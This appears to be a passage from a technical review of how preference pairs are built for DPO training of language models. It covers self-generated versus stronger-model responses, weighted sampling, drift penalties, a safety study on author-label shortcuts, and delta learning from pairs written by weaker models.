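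Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of response, with these results after DPO:

| Policy | Responses | Mean reward | Consistency weight | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen's | 0.151 | 0.60 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Own | 0.144 | 1.01 | 48.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Begun by Qwen, continued by policy | 0.146 | 0.89 | 50.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Qwen's | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 |
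| Gemma-2-9B-it | Own | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Begun by Qwen, continued by policy | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 |

For Gemma, a short opening closed three-quarters of the reward gap between its own responses and Qwen's, while the consistency weight hardly changed. As the opening grew longer, the mean reward rose quickly up to about 10 tokens, then slowly up to 50, and then fell, while consistency fell throughout. Openings of 2 to 10 tokens produced the best policies.

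The choice of stronger model mattered much less with this method than with complete responses. Training Gemma on complete responses from another model, Athene-70B, gave a win rate of 57.2%, while training it on responses that Athene began and Gemma finished gave 70.1%.

Part of the gain over self-generated data comes from other settings. The policy continued the openings at a temperature of 0.6 but wrote its own responses at 0.8. When it also continued the openings at 0.8, the responses gave Gemma a win rate of 70.6%, so the opening accounts for about 2 of the 3.5 points. Wang and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and opening length for their method, but used settings recommended in earlier work for the self-generated baseline.

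They also had Gemma rewrite Qwen's complete answers in its own words. The rewritten responses had the same mean reward as Qwen's and a consistency weight of 0.68, but DPO on them gave 68.4%, no better than DPO on Gemma's own responses.

Staying close to the policy's own text mattered less for a weaker model. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with only supervised fine-tuning did better with Qwen's complete responses than with its own. Sun and colleagues similarly found that Zephyr initially gained more from UltraFeedback than from its own samples.

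### Sampling from a weighted product of two models

Two models can also share the choice of every token. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, combine the current policy πθ with the reference model π_ref. Both are versions of the same model, so their method, DPO-Mix-P, brings in no outside text. It draws some pairs entirely from the current policy. In the remaining pairs, the two responses come from different distributions:

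first response: proportional to πθ(y | x)^(3/2) · π_ref(y | x)^(−1/2)

second response: proportional to πθ(y | x)^(1/2) · π_ref(y | x)^(1/2)

In practice, the generator applies these weights to each token. For the first response, it subtracts 0.5 times the reference model's log-probability from 1.5 times the policy's. For the second, it averages the two log-probabilities. It then normalizes the results into probabilities.

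Suppose there are only two possible responses, and training has raised the probability of B from 0.2 to 0.5:

| Distribution | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Current policy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First response in the pair | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Second response in the pair | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The first distribution goes further in the direction training has taken, and the second goes part of the way back. A sample from the first differs from a sample from the second 56% of the time, compared with 50% for two ordinary samples from the policy. Before training begins, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both formulas give the policy's own distribution.

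DPO-Mix-P uses these weights because the DPO loss corrects errors more slowly in some pairs than in others. When the policy's implied rewards strongly favour one response, the logistic function is nearly flat, so an error in the implied reward difference produces only a small correction. The function's slope is p(1 − p), the same factor as in the Fisher formula, except that p is now the policy's predicted probability that the first response wins. The theoretical version of DPO-Mix-P draws pairs in proportion to 1 / (p(1 − p)), so that errors in all pairs shrink at similar rates.

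Shi and colleagues prove that this speeds up training in an idealised case, in which every response has its own parameter and the developer can compute the exact average gradient. After T steps, the error in any implied reward difference is at most 0.588^T when all pairs are equally likely, and at most 0.611^(2^T − 1) with their sampler. After five steps, these bounds are 0.07 and about 0.0000002. When the gradient estimates are noisy, as in real training, the proof guarantees only that the error falls to a level proportional to the noise.

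In Shi and colleagues' language model experiments, the practical advantage was much smaller. After three rounds, DPO-Mix-P beat the reference model on 80.7% of test prompts from Safe-RLHF, a safety dataset, compared with 78.3% for training on pairs drawn from the current policy alone. On a second set of prompts, the figures were 84.4% and 83.5%, and this difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. The same reward model was used to label the pairs and score the results, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are not enough. In Li and Khashabi's tests with a different judge, the Tülu policy trained with DPO-Mix-P on UltraFeedback had a win rate of 17.25%, about two points higher than with self-generated data alone and three points lower than with SimpleMix.

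### Unlabelled samples that limit drift

Self-generated responses can be useful even without labels. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) starts from a weakness of DPO on a fixed dataset: its loss depends only on the responses in the pairs. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third a probability of 0. If the pairs contain only the first two, a policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 has the same loss as the reference model, because the ratio between the first two has not changed. Nothing in the loss stops the third response from gaining probability.

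At each step, HyPO computes the ordinary DPO loss on existing pairs and samples fresh responses from the policy. It adds a penalty for sampled responses that have become more likely than they were under the reference model. The penalty estimates the Kullback-Leibler divergence by averaging log(πθ / π_ref) over the samples. This keeps the policy near its starting point, but because the samples are not labelled, they provide no information about which answers are better.

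Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The length-controlled win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. In a summarisation experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO reduced the divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%.

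In Li and Khashabi's tests on UltraFeedback, HyPO gave Tülu a win rate of 18.11%, almost four points higher than DPO did with the same pairs of other models' responses. Limiting drift may therefore explain some of the benefit of self-generated text in the data. SimpleMix, which uses labelled pairs of the policy's own responses instead of HyPO's penalty, scored 2.5 points higher than HyPO.

### Does the quality of the chosen response matter more?

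Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen responses matters more than their source or how much better they are than the rejected ones. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on UltraFeedback prompts with five responses each, which a reward model had ranked from best to worst. With the best response as the chosen one, changing the rejected response from the second-best to the worst raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%. With the worst response as the rejected one, changing the chosen response from the second-worst to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%.

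Improving the chosen response also widens the reward gap between it and the rejected response, so a second test measured the two effects separately. Raising the rewards of both responses by about 3 points, which kept the gap nearly constant, increased the win rate from 21.3% to 28.4%. Making only the rejected response worse, which widened the gap by about 3 points, increased the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%.

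Together with Xiao and colleagues' experiment, these results suggest that the choice of rejected response matters mainly when that response is either the worst of hundreds or almost as good as the chosen one.

Pan and colleagues also derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss, assuming that chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · ( π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x) )^(1/β)

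Here π_w and π_l are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to π_w, so the policy learns to write like the chosen responses and no better. The formula gives weaker support for the claim that rejected responses matter little. With the paper's β of 0.1, the exponent is 10, so a response that is twice as common among chosen as among rejected responses has its probability multiplied by 1,024 before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Modest changes in the rejected responses could therefore have large effects at the exact minimum of the loss, although two epochs of training probably stop well short of it.

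A second result is that when the chosen response is fixed and the rejected one always comes from the current policy, DPO with a small β is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. This is because the method rejects all the policy's samples, good or bad. Pushing down the probability of every response in proportion to how often the policy writes it has no average effect, since the probabilities must still add up to 1. In the paper's experiment on UltraFeedback, this kind of DPO had a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses.

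This does not contradict Tajwar and colleagues' argument for lowering the probability of some of the policy's own responses. In ordinary self-generated pairs, the labeller chooses which of the two samples to reject, so training lowers the probability of bad responses more often than good ones, and these decreases do not cancel out.

### Pairing the policy's best answer with an existing one

Pan and colleagues did find that a small share of self-generated responses helped. They followed a procedure from Tülu 3, an open project from 2024 that also produced the starting model in this experiment and in one of Li and Khashabi's. It generates all the policy's responses before training begins and builds the pairs as follows:

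1. Select a share of the prompts in an existing preference dataset.
2. Sample eight responses to each from the policy, at a temperature of 0.6, and keep the one with the highest reward.
3. Compare it with the dataset's chosen response. The one with the higher reward becomes the chosen response in a new pair, and the other becomes the rejected one.
4. Discard the old rejected response, and leave the pairs for all other prompts unchanged.

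Unlike SimpleMix, this procedure puts responses from both sources into the same pair. If the policy's best response loses, the preferred response is better than all eight of the policy's attempts. If it wins, training reinforces a good answer that the policy can already produce. The two responses can also differ in a style that only one source uses, and the policy could then learn that style along with the quality.

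The results depended on how good the existing chosen responses were:

| Mean reward of chosen responses | No own responses (%) | 10% of pairs with own responses (%) | 20% of pairs with own responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.93 | 34.5 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| −4.18 | 25.8 | 27.7 | 27.4 |

With good chosen responses, accuracy on GSM8K also rose from 80.8% to about 82%, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 58.6% to below 57%. The gains in the second row may be smaller than shown, because the baseline of 25.8% matches a result that the paper reports elsewhere for chosen responses with a mean reward of −4.90. The paper's result for −4.18 is 26.7%, and with that baseline the gains would be one percentage point or less.

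It is also unclear how often the policy's responses became the chosen ones. The procedure allows this, but the paper describes them as rejected responses and reports the same mean reward for the chosen responses at every share. If the policy's responses were always rejected, the gain must come from contrasting good existing answers with the policy's best attempts, which would be hard to reconcile with the view that rejected responses matter little.

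Pan and colleagues used no more than 20% self-generated data because earlier work had found that too much can make training unstable. Li and Khashabi got their best results at 50% with the same starting model, but the policy wrote both responses in their self-generated pairs. The best share may therefore depend on how the developer builds the pairs.

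## A stronger model's answer as chosen, the policy's own as rejected: a safety experiment

The Tülu 3 procedure compares the rewards of two responses to decide which one to prefer. A simpler recipe skips the comparison and always treats the stronger model's response as the chosen one. Intel's orca_dpo_pairs dataset, for example, sets GPT-4's responses against those of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, a different team from InCo-DPO's) tested this recipe for safety training. The resulting models gave harmful answers far more often than models trained on pairs that the policy wrote alone.

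### Seven ways to build 10,000 pairs

The policies were six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two versions each of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Each had supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from Safe-RLHF, then three epochs of DPO on 10,000 pairs. The researchers built the pairs in seven ways:

- The policy writes several responses, and a reward model picks the best and the worst.
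- A larger model writes the chosen response and the policy writes the rejected one.
- GPT-4o writes the chosen response and the policy writes the rejected one.
- The chosen response comes from the existing dataset and the policy writes the rejected one.
- The six policies all answer, and a reward model picks the best and the worst.
- Eleven models answer (the six policies, four larger models and GPT-4o), and a reward model picks the best and the worst.
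- Both responses come from the existing dataset, with its human labels.

In the three recipes that pair the policy with an outside source, nobody checks which response is better.

To test general ability, the researchers built the pairs from UltraFeedback prompts and averaged scores on five multiple-choice benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B's average ranged from 0.56 to 0.58, and no other policy's average varied more. Some scores on individual benchmarks changed more than the averages did. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 0.37 on MMLU and 0.50 on TruthfulQA when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, compared with 0.43 and 0.39 after training on its own pairs. All six policies did better on TruthfulQA with GPT-4o's pairs than with their own, by 0.04 to 0.11. Multiple-choice tests also measure little of how a policy writes, and most of the differences in the earlier experiments were in the writing.

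For the safety test, the team trained separate policies on pairs built from Safe-RLHF prompts and gave each policy 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a score of 5 counted as harmful. The percentages of harmful answers were:

| Policy | Policy alone | Human-labelled pairs | Pool of 11 | Pool of 6 | Larger model + policy | GPT-4o + policy | Dataset's chosen + policy |
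|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10 | 22 | 25 | 39 | 47 | 53 | 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 27 | 30 | 26 | 50 | 56 | 64 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3 | 25 | 5 | 17 | 62 | 52 | 56 |
| Qwen2-7B | 27 | 35 | 30 | 45 | 69 | 66 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 41 | 39 | 40 | 68 | 66 | 68 |

Every policy gave the fewest harmful answers after training on its own pairs. The three recipes that label responses chosen or rejected by their source gave the highest rates, at least 29 points above the policy's own pairs in each row. The strength of the outside model made little difference. The average rate was 57% with the chosen responses from Safe-RLHF, which were written by models derived from Alpaca, compared with 54% with GPT-4o's responses and 55% with the larger models'. Training on the policy's own pairs was also safest when the team repeated the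 experiment with prompts from Anthropic's preference dataset.

### How a policy could learn who wrote what

Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy learns to recognise the author of a response instead of learning what makes it safe. Suppose a prompt asks for help getting into someone else's email account. GPT-4o refuses in polished prose, and the policy gives clumsy instructions. The pair differs in both style and safety, and three labellers with quite different values would all label it in the same way:

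| Response | Reward if only safety counts | Reward if only polish counts | Reward if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished and safe (chosen) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Clumsy and unsafe (rejected) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clumsy and safe | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Polished and unsafe | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, each labeller prefers the first response to the second with probability 0.95. Only responses of the kinds in the last two rows would distinguish the labellers, and the dataset contains neither kind. A policy that learns to value polish therefore fits these pairs as well as one that learns to value safety.

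In real data, style can predict the label better than safety does. When the policy also refuses, both responses are safe, but GPT-4o's refusal is still labeled as chosen. The chosen response therefore has GPT-4o's style in every pair but is safer than the rejected one in only some of them.

Style also affects tokens throughout the response, while the decision to refuse often falls in the first few. Suppose both responses have 300 tokens. If training makes each token of the chosen response 8% more likely and each token of the rejected one 7% less likely, the difference in log-probability grows by about 45. With the β of 0.1 that Wang and colleagues used, this cuts the DPO loss from 0.693 to about 0.01 and the factor 1 − a in the gradient from 0.5 to about 0.01. The pair then has almost no further effect on the policy, even if the policy has learned nothing about when to refuse.

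The training curves fit this account. The loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's responses were chosen, but declined slowly and stayed fairly high with the policy's own pairs.

The researchers also trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a text, to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, nearly all of them scored close to 1 and the policy's close to 0, with almost no overlap. The scores overlapped much more when the policy wrote both. Across six policies and seven datasets, the rate of harmful answers was lowest when the classifier's loss was intermediate. Wang and colleagues propose that pairs that are very easy to tell apart let the policy rely on superficial features, while very hard pairs differ too little in safety or have contradictory labels.

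They then tried to find the superficial feature. They started, apparently with Llama-2-7B, from pairs of a dataset response and a policy response, which had given 51% harmful answers. The rate was 49% after they matched the average lengths of the two sides, 60% after they removed formatting debris, and 53% after they kept only pairs with equal relevance scores. With 100 prompts, the standard error of a rate near 50% is 5 points, so none of these changes is clearly different from zero.

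A likely reason is that a model's responses carry too many signs of their author to remove one at a time. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers to identify which model wrote a text. Accuracy was 97.1% for five commercial chat models and 96.3% for four open-weight ones. Instructing the open-weight models to write one short paragraph lowered accuracy only to 93.0%, and instructing them to use plain text lowered it to 91.4%. Shuffling the words of each response barely affected accuracy, and even a single token was enough for about 50%. Classifiers trained to tell apart five sampling temperatures of one model reached 37.9%, against 20% for guessing. Two responses sampled from the same policy therefore offer few clues for telling them apart, whatever the temperature.

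These classifiers show that the clue is available, and two other papers give more direct evidence that preference training can make a model rely on such clues. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B with DPO on 8,000 multiple-choice questions, each with a hint in the prompt that always marked the right answer. When the researchers moved the hint to a wrong answer, the model scored that answer highest on 62% of 300 questions with a β of 0.1, and on 81% with a β of 0.05. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), a study of models that choose between products, preference training created a preference for an invented source that had repeatedly accompanied the chosen response. Neither experiment concerned the authorship of the text, but in both the policy learned to rely on a feature that merely accompanied the chosen response.

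### Wrong labels and other explanations

The paper does not report how often the policy gave harmful answers before DPO, so it is unclear whether pairing the policy's answers with GPT-4o's made the policy less safe or only failed to make it safer.

Training on the policy's own pairs also gave the lowest average harm scores, which use the whole scale, for all six policies, though the lead over the 11-model pool was sometimes tiny (1.30 against 1.32 for Mistral-7B-v0.3). The results were different on a second measure, which looks for stock phrases of refusal. There, the 11-model pool gave a lower rate of harmful answers than the policy's own pairs in five cases and the same rate in the sixth. The paper's sample answers suggest why. The Llama-2 policy trained on the pool refused with "Sorry, but I can't complete this task", while the one trained on its own pairs called the request inappropriate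 without apologising. A search for stock phrases can miss the second kind of refusal, so GPT-4o's scores are probably the better guide. A policy that also refused harmless requests would still do well on both measures, and the paper reports no test for that.

The comparison also changes both which model wrote the chosen responses and how the pairs were labeled. A reward model picked the better response in the policy's own pairs, but in the pairs with GPT-4o, GPT-4o's response was always labeled as chosen. If it was sometimes the less safe one, some labels were wrong. The paper describes versions in which a reward model labels the mixed pairs, which would separate the effects of the two changes, but its full table of safety results doesn't include them.

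Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, made this comparison for general instruction-following. Gemma-2-9B-IT and Mistral-7B-Instruct each wrote one response to 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In one dataset a reward model picked the winner, which was Gemma's response about 70% of the time. In the other, Gemma's response always won. The table gives length-controlled win rates with GPT-4o mini as the judge:

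| Training data | Llama-2-7B-Chat (%) | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.57 | 14.15 |
| Policy's own responses | 22.36 | 22.80 |
| Both responses by Gemma | 15.89 | 24.57 |
| Gemma and Mistral, reward model decides | 14.13 | 20.01 |
| Gemma and Mistral, Gemma always wins | 13.26 | 10.31 |

The 1-billion-parameter Llama did nearly ten points worse when the stronger model's response was always labeled as chosen than when a reward model labeled the same texts, and it ended up worse than before training. The larger Llama did less than one point worse. Huang and Goyal found consistent differences in style between the two models' responses, such as more emojis in Gemma's, and these appeared in the policy's answers after training, which is the clearest sign that a policy picks up the chosen author's habits. But the reward model's labels both correct about 30% of the pairs and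 break the perfect link between author and label, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Rejecting the policy's own text may also do damage. In Wang and colleagues' mixed pairs, training lowers the probability of every policy response, including refusals. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that lowering the probability of rejected responses can dominate the update, because the loss depends on the logarithms of the probabilities. Halving a rejected response's probability from 2% to 1% reduces the loss as much as doubling a chosen response's from 40% to 80%. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) reports a related pattern in models that learn to write code from a teacher's examples, where sources of rejected responses to which the student assigned lower probability were associated with better results.

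An earlier experiment found a similar failure outside safety. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 32,000 pairs with GPT-4-turbo's response as chosen and the policy's own as rejected. They tested 18 checkpoints on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. DPO lowered the average score by 6.9 points on one version and 4.4 on the other, while supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses raised it by 0.5 and 2.7. So GPT-4-turbo's responses were useful to imitate, and the harm came from contrasting them with the policy's. This casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' view that the problem is specific to safety, since their multiple-choice benchmarks may not have been sensitive enough to detect it elsewhere.

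D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also had GPT-4-turbo make small improvements to the policy's own answer and used the revision as the chosen response. During training, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses moved much as they did with the unrelated GPT-4-turbo answers, but the results were very different. The revisions changed the average score by −1.7 and +2.8 points with DPO, and they gave the largest gains in the study with a loss designed to raise the chosen response's probability. Rapid separation of the chosen and rejected probabilities is therefore weak evidence of a harmful shortcut, because it also happens when most of the differences in a pair are improvements.

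The curve relating the classifier's loss to harmful answers has the same weakness. A refusal and a harmful answer are easy to tell apart even if one model wrote both, so a larger gap in safety also makes pairs more separable. The seven datasets differ in authors, labelling and quality gap all at once, so the curve shows only that separability and harm are related across them.

### Results that complicate the advice to use one author

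Razin and colleagues' experiment seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' result. DPO on the policy's own pairs more than halved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate, while human-labelled pairs from many models did not cause such a drop. Refusal rates also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, and when they trained only on pairs of two harmful answers.

The results probably differ because of what the pairs contained. Their policies were finished chat models that already refused most requests, and they drew only two samples per prompt. Wang and colleagues started from models with only supervised fine-tuning and had a reward model pick the best and worst of several samples, which should produce more pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer. In the human-labelled data, people judged each response, so no model's responses were always chosen. Both experiments are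 consistent with the view that the responses in a safety pair should differ clearly in safety, and that the label should not be predictable from which model wrote the response.

A third possibility is that neither source helps. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three failed attempts to use DPO to stop a small Brazilian-Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests, one with the model's own pairs and two with other models' or third-party data. The paper warns that DPO can widen the difference between two given responses without changing the first token the model writes, which determines whether it refuses.

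The training method can matter as much as the choice of model that writes the responses. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) tested POET, a change to DPO that puts more weight on the openings of responses, on existing Safe-RLHF pairs. The share of answers that an automatic classifier rated safe rose from 45.2% to 82.1% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 78.3% to 87.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. This fits the earlier calculation, since differences in style are less likely to outweigh the decision to refuse in a shorter text.

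Two 2026 studies of reasoning models support using self-generated safety data in training without preference pairs. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) prompted models to write refusals, filtered them with a safety classifier and fine-tuned the models on the result. This made the models substantially safer while keeping their reasoning competitive. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a frozen copy of the model, given extra safety instructions, corrected the model's own samples token by token. This balanced safety and reasoning better than using an outside teacher, with the largest gain, 8.85 points, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Neither method uses rejected responses, so the policy cannot lower its loss by learning which model's responses are preferred. Part of the benefit of self-generated text must therefore come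 from something other than avoiding this shortcut, probably from the text's closeness to what the policy already writes.

A perfect link between author and label is not always harmful. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics pairs in which one model wrote every chosen response and a weaker model wrote every rejected one. The policy's results in science and code improved steadily as the gap in ability between the two models widened. Such pairs can succeed even when both models are weaker than the policy, provided that the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones mostly in having better reasoning.

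## Pairs written by two weaker models: the delta learning experiments

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) claim in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that when one response is better than another in some useful respect, a policy can learn from the difference, or "delta", even if its own answer would have been as good as either. On this view, chosen responses often don't need to be better than anything the policy can already write, although developers usually want them to be. To test this, they look for cases where imitating the chosen response does not help the policy, so any gain must come from the contrast between the two responses.

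### The same text as an example and as half of a pair

They first removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. This left Vicuna-33B as the strongest author. They then trained two Llama policies on the remaining data, once with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses and once with DPO on the pairs. The average scores on eight benchmarks were:

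| Policy | Before training | After imitating the chosen responses | After DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The gains from DPO are small, but imitation of the same text cost the larger policy nearly eight points.

The next experiment replaced quality with something easy to count, the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote responses with an exact number of bold sections, and the researchers trained the same model on about 16,000 examples. They then counted the sections in its answers to new prompts:

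| Training | Sections in chosen response | Sections in rejected response | Average sections after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 5.9 |
| Imitation | 9 | n/a | 24.6 |
| Imitation | 3 | n/a | 4.4 |
| Imitation | 2 | n/a | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Imitating responses with three sections made the policy write fewer sections than before, while training it to prefer three sections to two made it write 81.1. The last two rows show that the difference in section count caused the increase. Imitation also made the policy write more sections than its examples had, most of all when they had nine, so the difference in section count may not account for the whole excess.

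A third experiment again looked at general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family answered 50,000 prompts with greedy decoding (temperature 0), which always picks the most likely token. The larger model was then trained with its own answers as the chosen responses and the smaller model's as the rejected ones. Its average benchmark score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, even though the chosen responses were no better than what it already wrote. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses lowered it to 63.2. These differences are small, and individual benchmarks moved in both directions, with instruction-following rising by 1.8 points and a test of general reasoning falling by 1.3.

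### A full recipe without a judge

Geng and colleagues then tried to replace the preference data of Tülu 3. Models with up to 72 billion parameters had written the original responses and GPT-4o had scored them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting checkpoint, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but used Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct to write every chosen response and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct to write every rejected one. No person or model compared the responses, and generating them took about 6% of the original computation.

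The researchers built two more datasets in the same way from other small models. The table gives the policy's average on 11 benchmarks and three of the individual scores. The AlpacaEval score is the length-controlled win rate.

| Training data | Chosen author's own average | Policy's average | GSM8K | MATH | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 57.2 | 76.0 | 31.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 79.8 | 39.9 | 15.8 |
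| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 81.5 | 40.9 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 83.4 | 42.6 | 36.1 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | n/a | 63.0 | 84.2 | 42.6 | 32.8 |

The 0.4-point lead over Tülu 3's data is best read as a tie, because the researchers kept the best of five random seeds for their best dataset (a practice they took from Tülu 3). Even a tie is surprising, since GPT-4o rated Tülu 3's chosen responses 4.44 out of 5 on average and those of the 3-billion-parameter model only 3.98.

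The models that wrote the chosen responses were better than the policy at MATH. Qwen 3B scored 63.1 and Qwen 1.5B scored 41.6, while the policy scored 31.2. The gains on MATH may therefore be ordinary learning from a stronger model. GSM8K gives clearer evidence that a weaker model's responses can help. Qwen 1.5B scored 66.2 there, ten points below the policy, and pairs that used its responses as the chosen ones still raised the policy's score by nearly four points.

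The recipe also raised the average of a second checkpoint, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0. Training on the preference data its developers had made for it gave 54.8. When GPT-4o relabelled the best dataset for Tülu, 80.5% of its labels matched the rule that the larger model's response is better. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the rule.

### How wide the gap has to be

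Geng and colleagues studied the size of the gap using all seven Qwen 2.5 chat models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each of the 21 pairs of a larger and a smaller model wrote a dataset of 100,000 comparisons. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, and the gap is the difference between two models' average scores. The policy's results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 and then levelled off. Tülu 3's dataset fell on the same curve.

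Three kinds of dataset did not follow the usual relationship between the gap and the gains. When Qwen 1.5B wrote the chosen responses, the gains were smaller than expected from the gap, perhaps because this model is so much weaker than the policy. When the 72B model wrote the chosen responses and either the 32B or the 14B model wrote the rejected ones, training made the policy worse. In both cases, the chosen and the rejected responses became less probable during training. The researchers suspect that the policy learned to avoid good answers, because even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

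With DPO, using a stronger model to write the chosen responses helped until that model was roughly as strong as the policy, and made little difference beyond that. Imitating the responses, by contrast, helped only when the model that wrote them was stronger than the policy, and the gains kept growing with that model's strength. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model still gave larger gains than imitating the 72B model.

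Pan and colleagues trained the same checkpoint and concluded that the quality of the chosen response matters most. The two findings would be consistent if their weaker chosen responses were below the level at which quality stops mattering. This remains a guess because the experiments also used different measures, AlpacaEval win rates in one and an average of 11 benchmarks in the other.

### Why two poor teachers can improve a better student

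Geng and colleagues prove that such learning is possible in a much simpler setting, logistic regression, where a model only answers yes or no. Each question is a list of random numbers, and the right answer is yes if a certain weighted sum of them is positive. A model is its own list of weights, which one can picture as an arrow. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the correct one: 80% at 36 degrees and 50% at 90 degrees. Training raises the student's probability of giving a better teacher's answer and lowers its probability of giving a worse teacher's answer. The argument has four steps:

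1. When the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel, so only their disagreements change the student.
2. Averaged over many questions, the change points along the better teacher's arrow minus the worse teacher's arrow, with both arrows scaled to the same length.
3. The better teacher's arrow reaches further in the correct direction, so the difference between the arrows points partly in that direction, however poor both teachers are.
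4. The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors, which do the most damage when they line up with the student's own. Random arrows in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so this rarely happens.

Training improves the student if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · s

Here α_c, α_r and α₀ are the cosines of the angles that the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student make with the correct vector. The number s measures how far the teachers' errors line up with the student's. In the paper's example, the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least nine in ten such pairs of teachers improve the student.

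The theorem guarantees an improvement, but not a large one. If all the errors in this example were exactly at right angles to one another, stopping training at the best point would raise the student's accuracy from 80% to 80.2%. Training indefinitely would lower it to 57%, because the student's arrow would turn towards the difference between the teachers, which is mostly error. The proof therefore requires training to stop early. It also requires the teachers' errors to be unrelated to the student's, which is doubtful for language models trained on much of the same text.

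### Why an obvious winner can make a useful pair

By the Fisher formula, a labeller's verdict on a good response and a much worse one adds almost no information about the labeller's values. But the delta recipe has no verdict, so the formula doesn't apply. The choice of models fixes the label before either response is written, and a wider quality gap makes that label right more often.

Suppose a labeller's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the larger model's response always has the higher reward by the same amount. For every 100 pairs, the rule would give the following labels:

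| Reward difference | Labels that match the labeller's preference | Labels that contradict it | Surplus of matching labels | Fisher factor p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62 | 38 | 24 | 0.235 |
| 1 | 73 | 27 | 46 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 88 | 12 | 76 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 98 | 2 | 96 | 0.018 |

If each wrong label roughly cancels a right one, the surplus of right labels over wrong ones indicates how strongly the dataset moves the policy in the right direction. An agreement rate of 80.5%, for example, gives a surplus of 61 per 100 pairs. The surplus rises quickly and then flattens, much as the gains do across the 21 datasets, although the gaps in those datasets are on a different scale.

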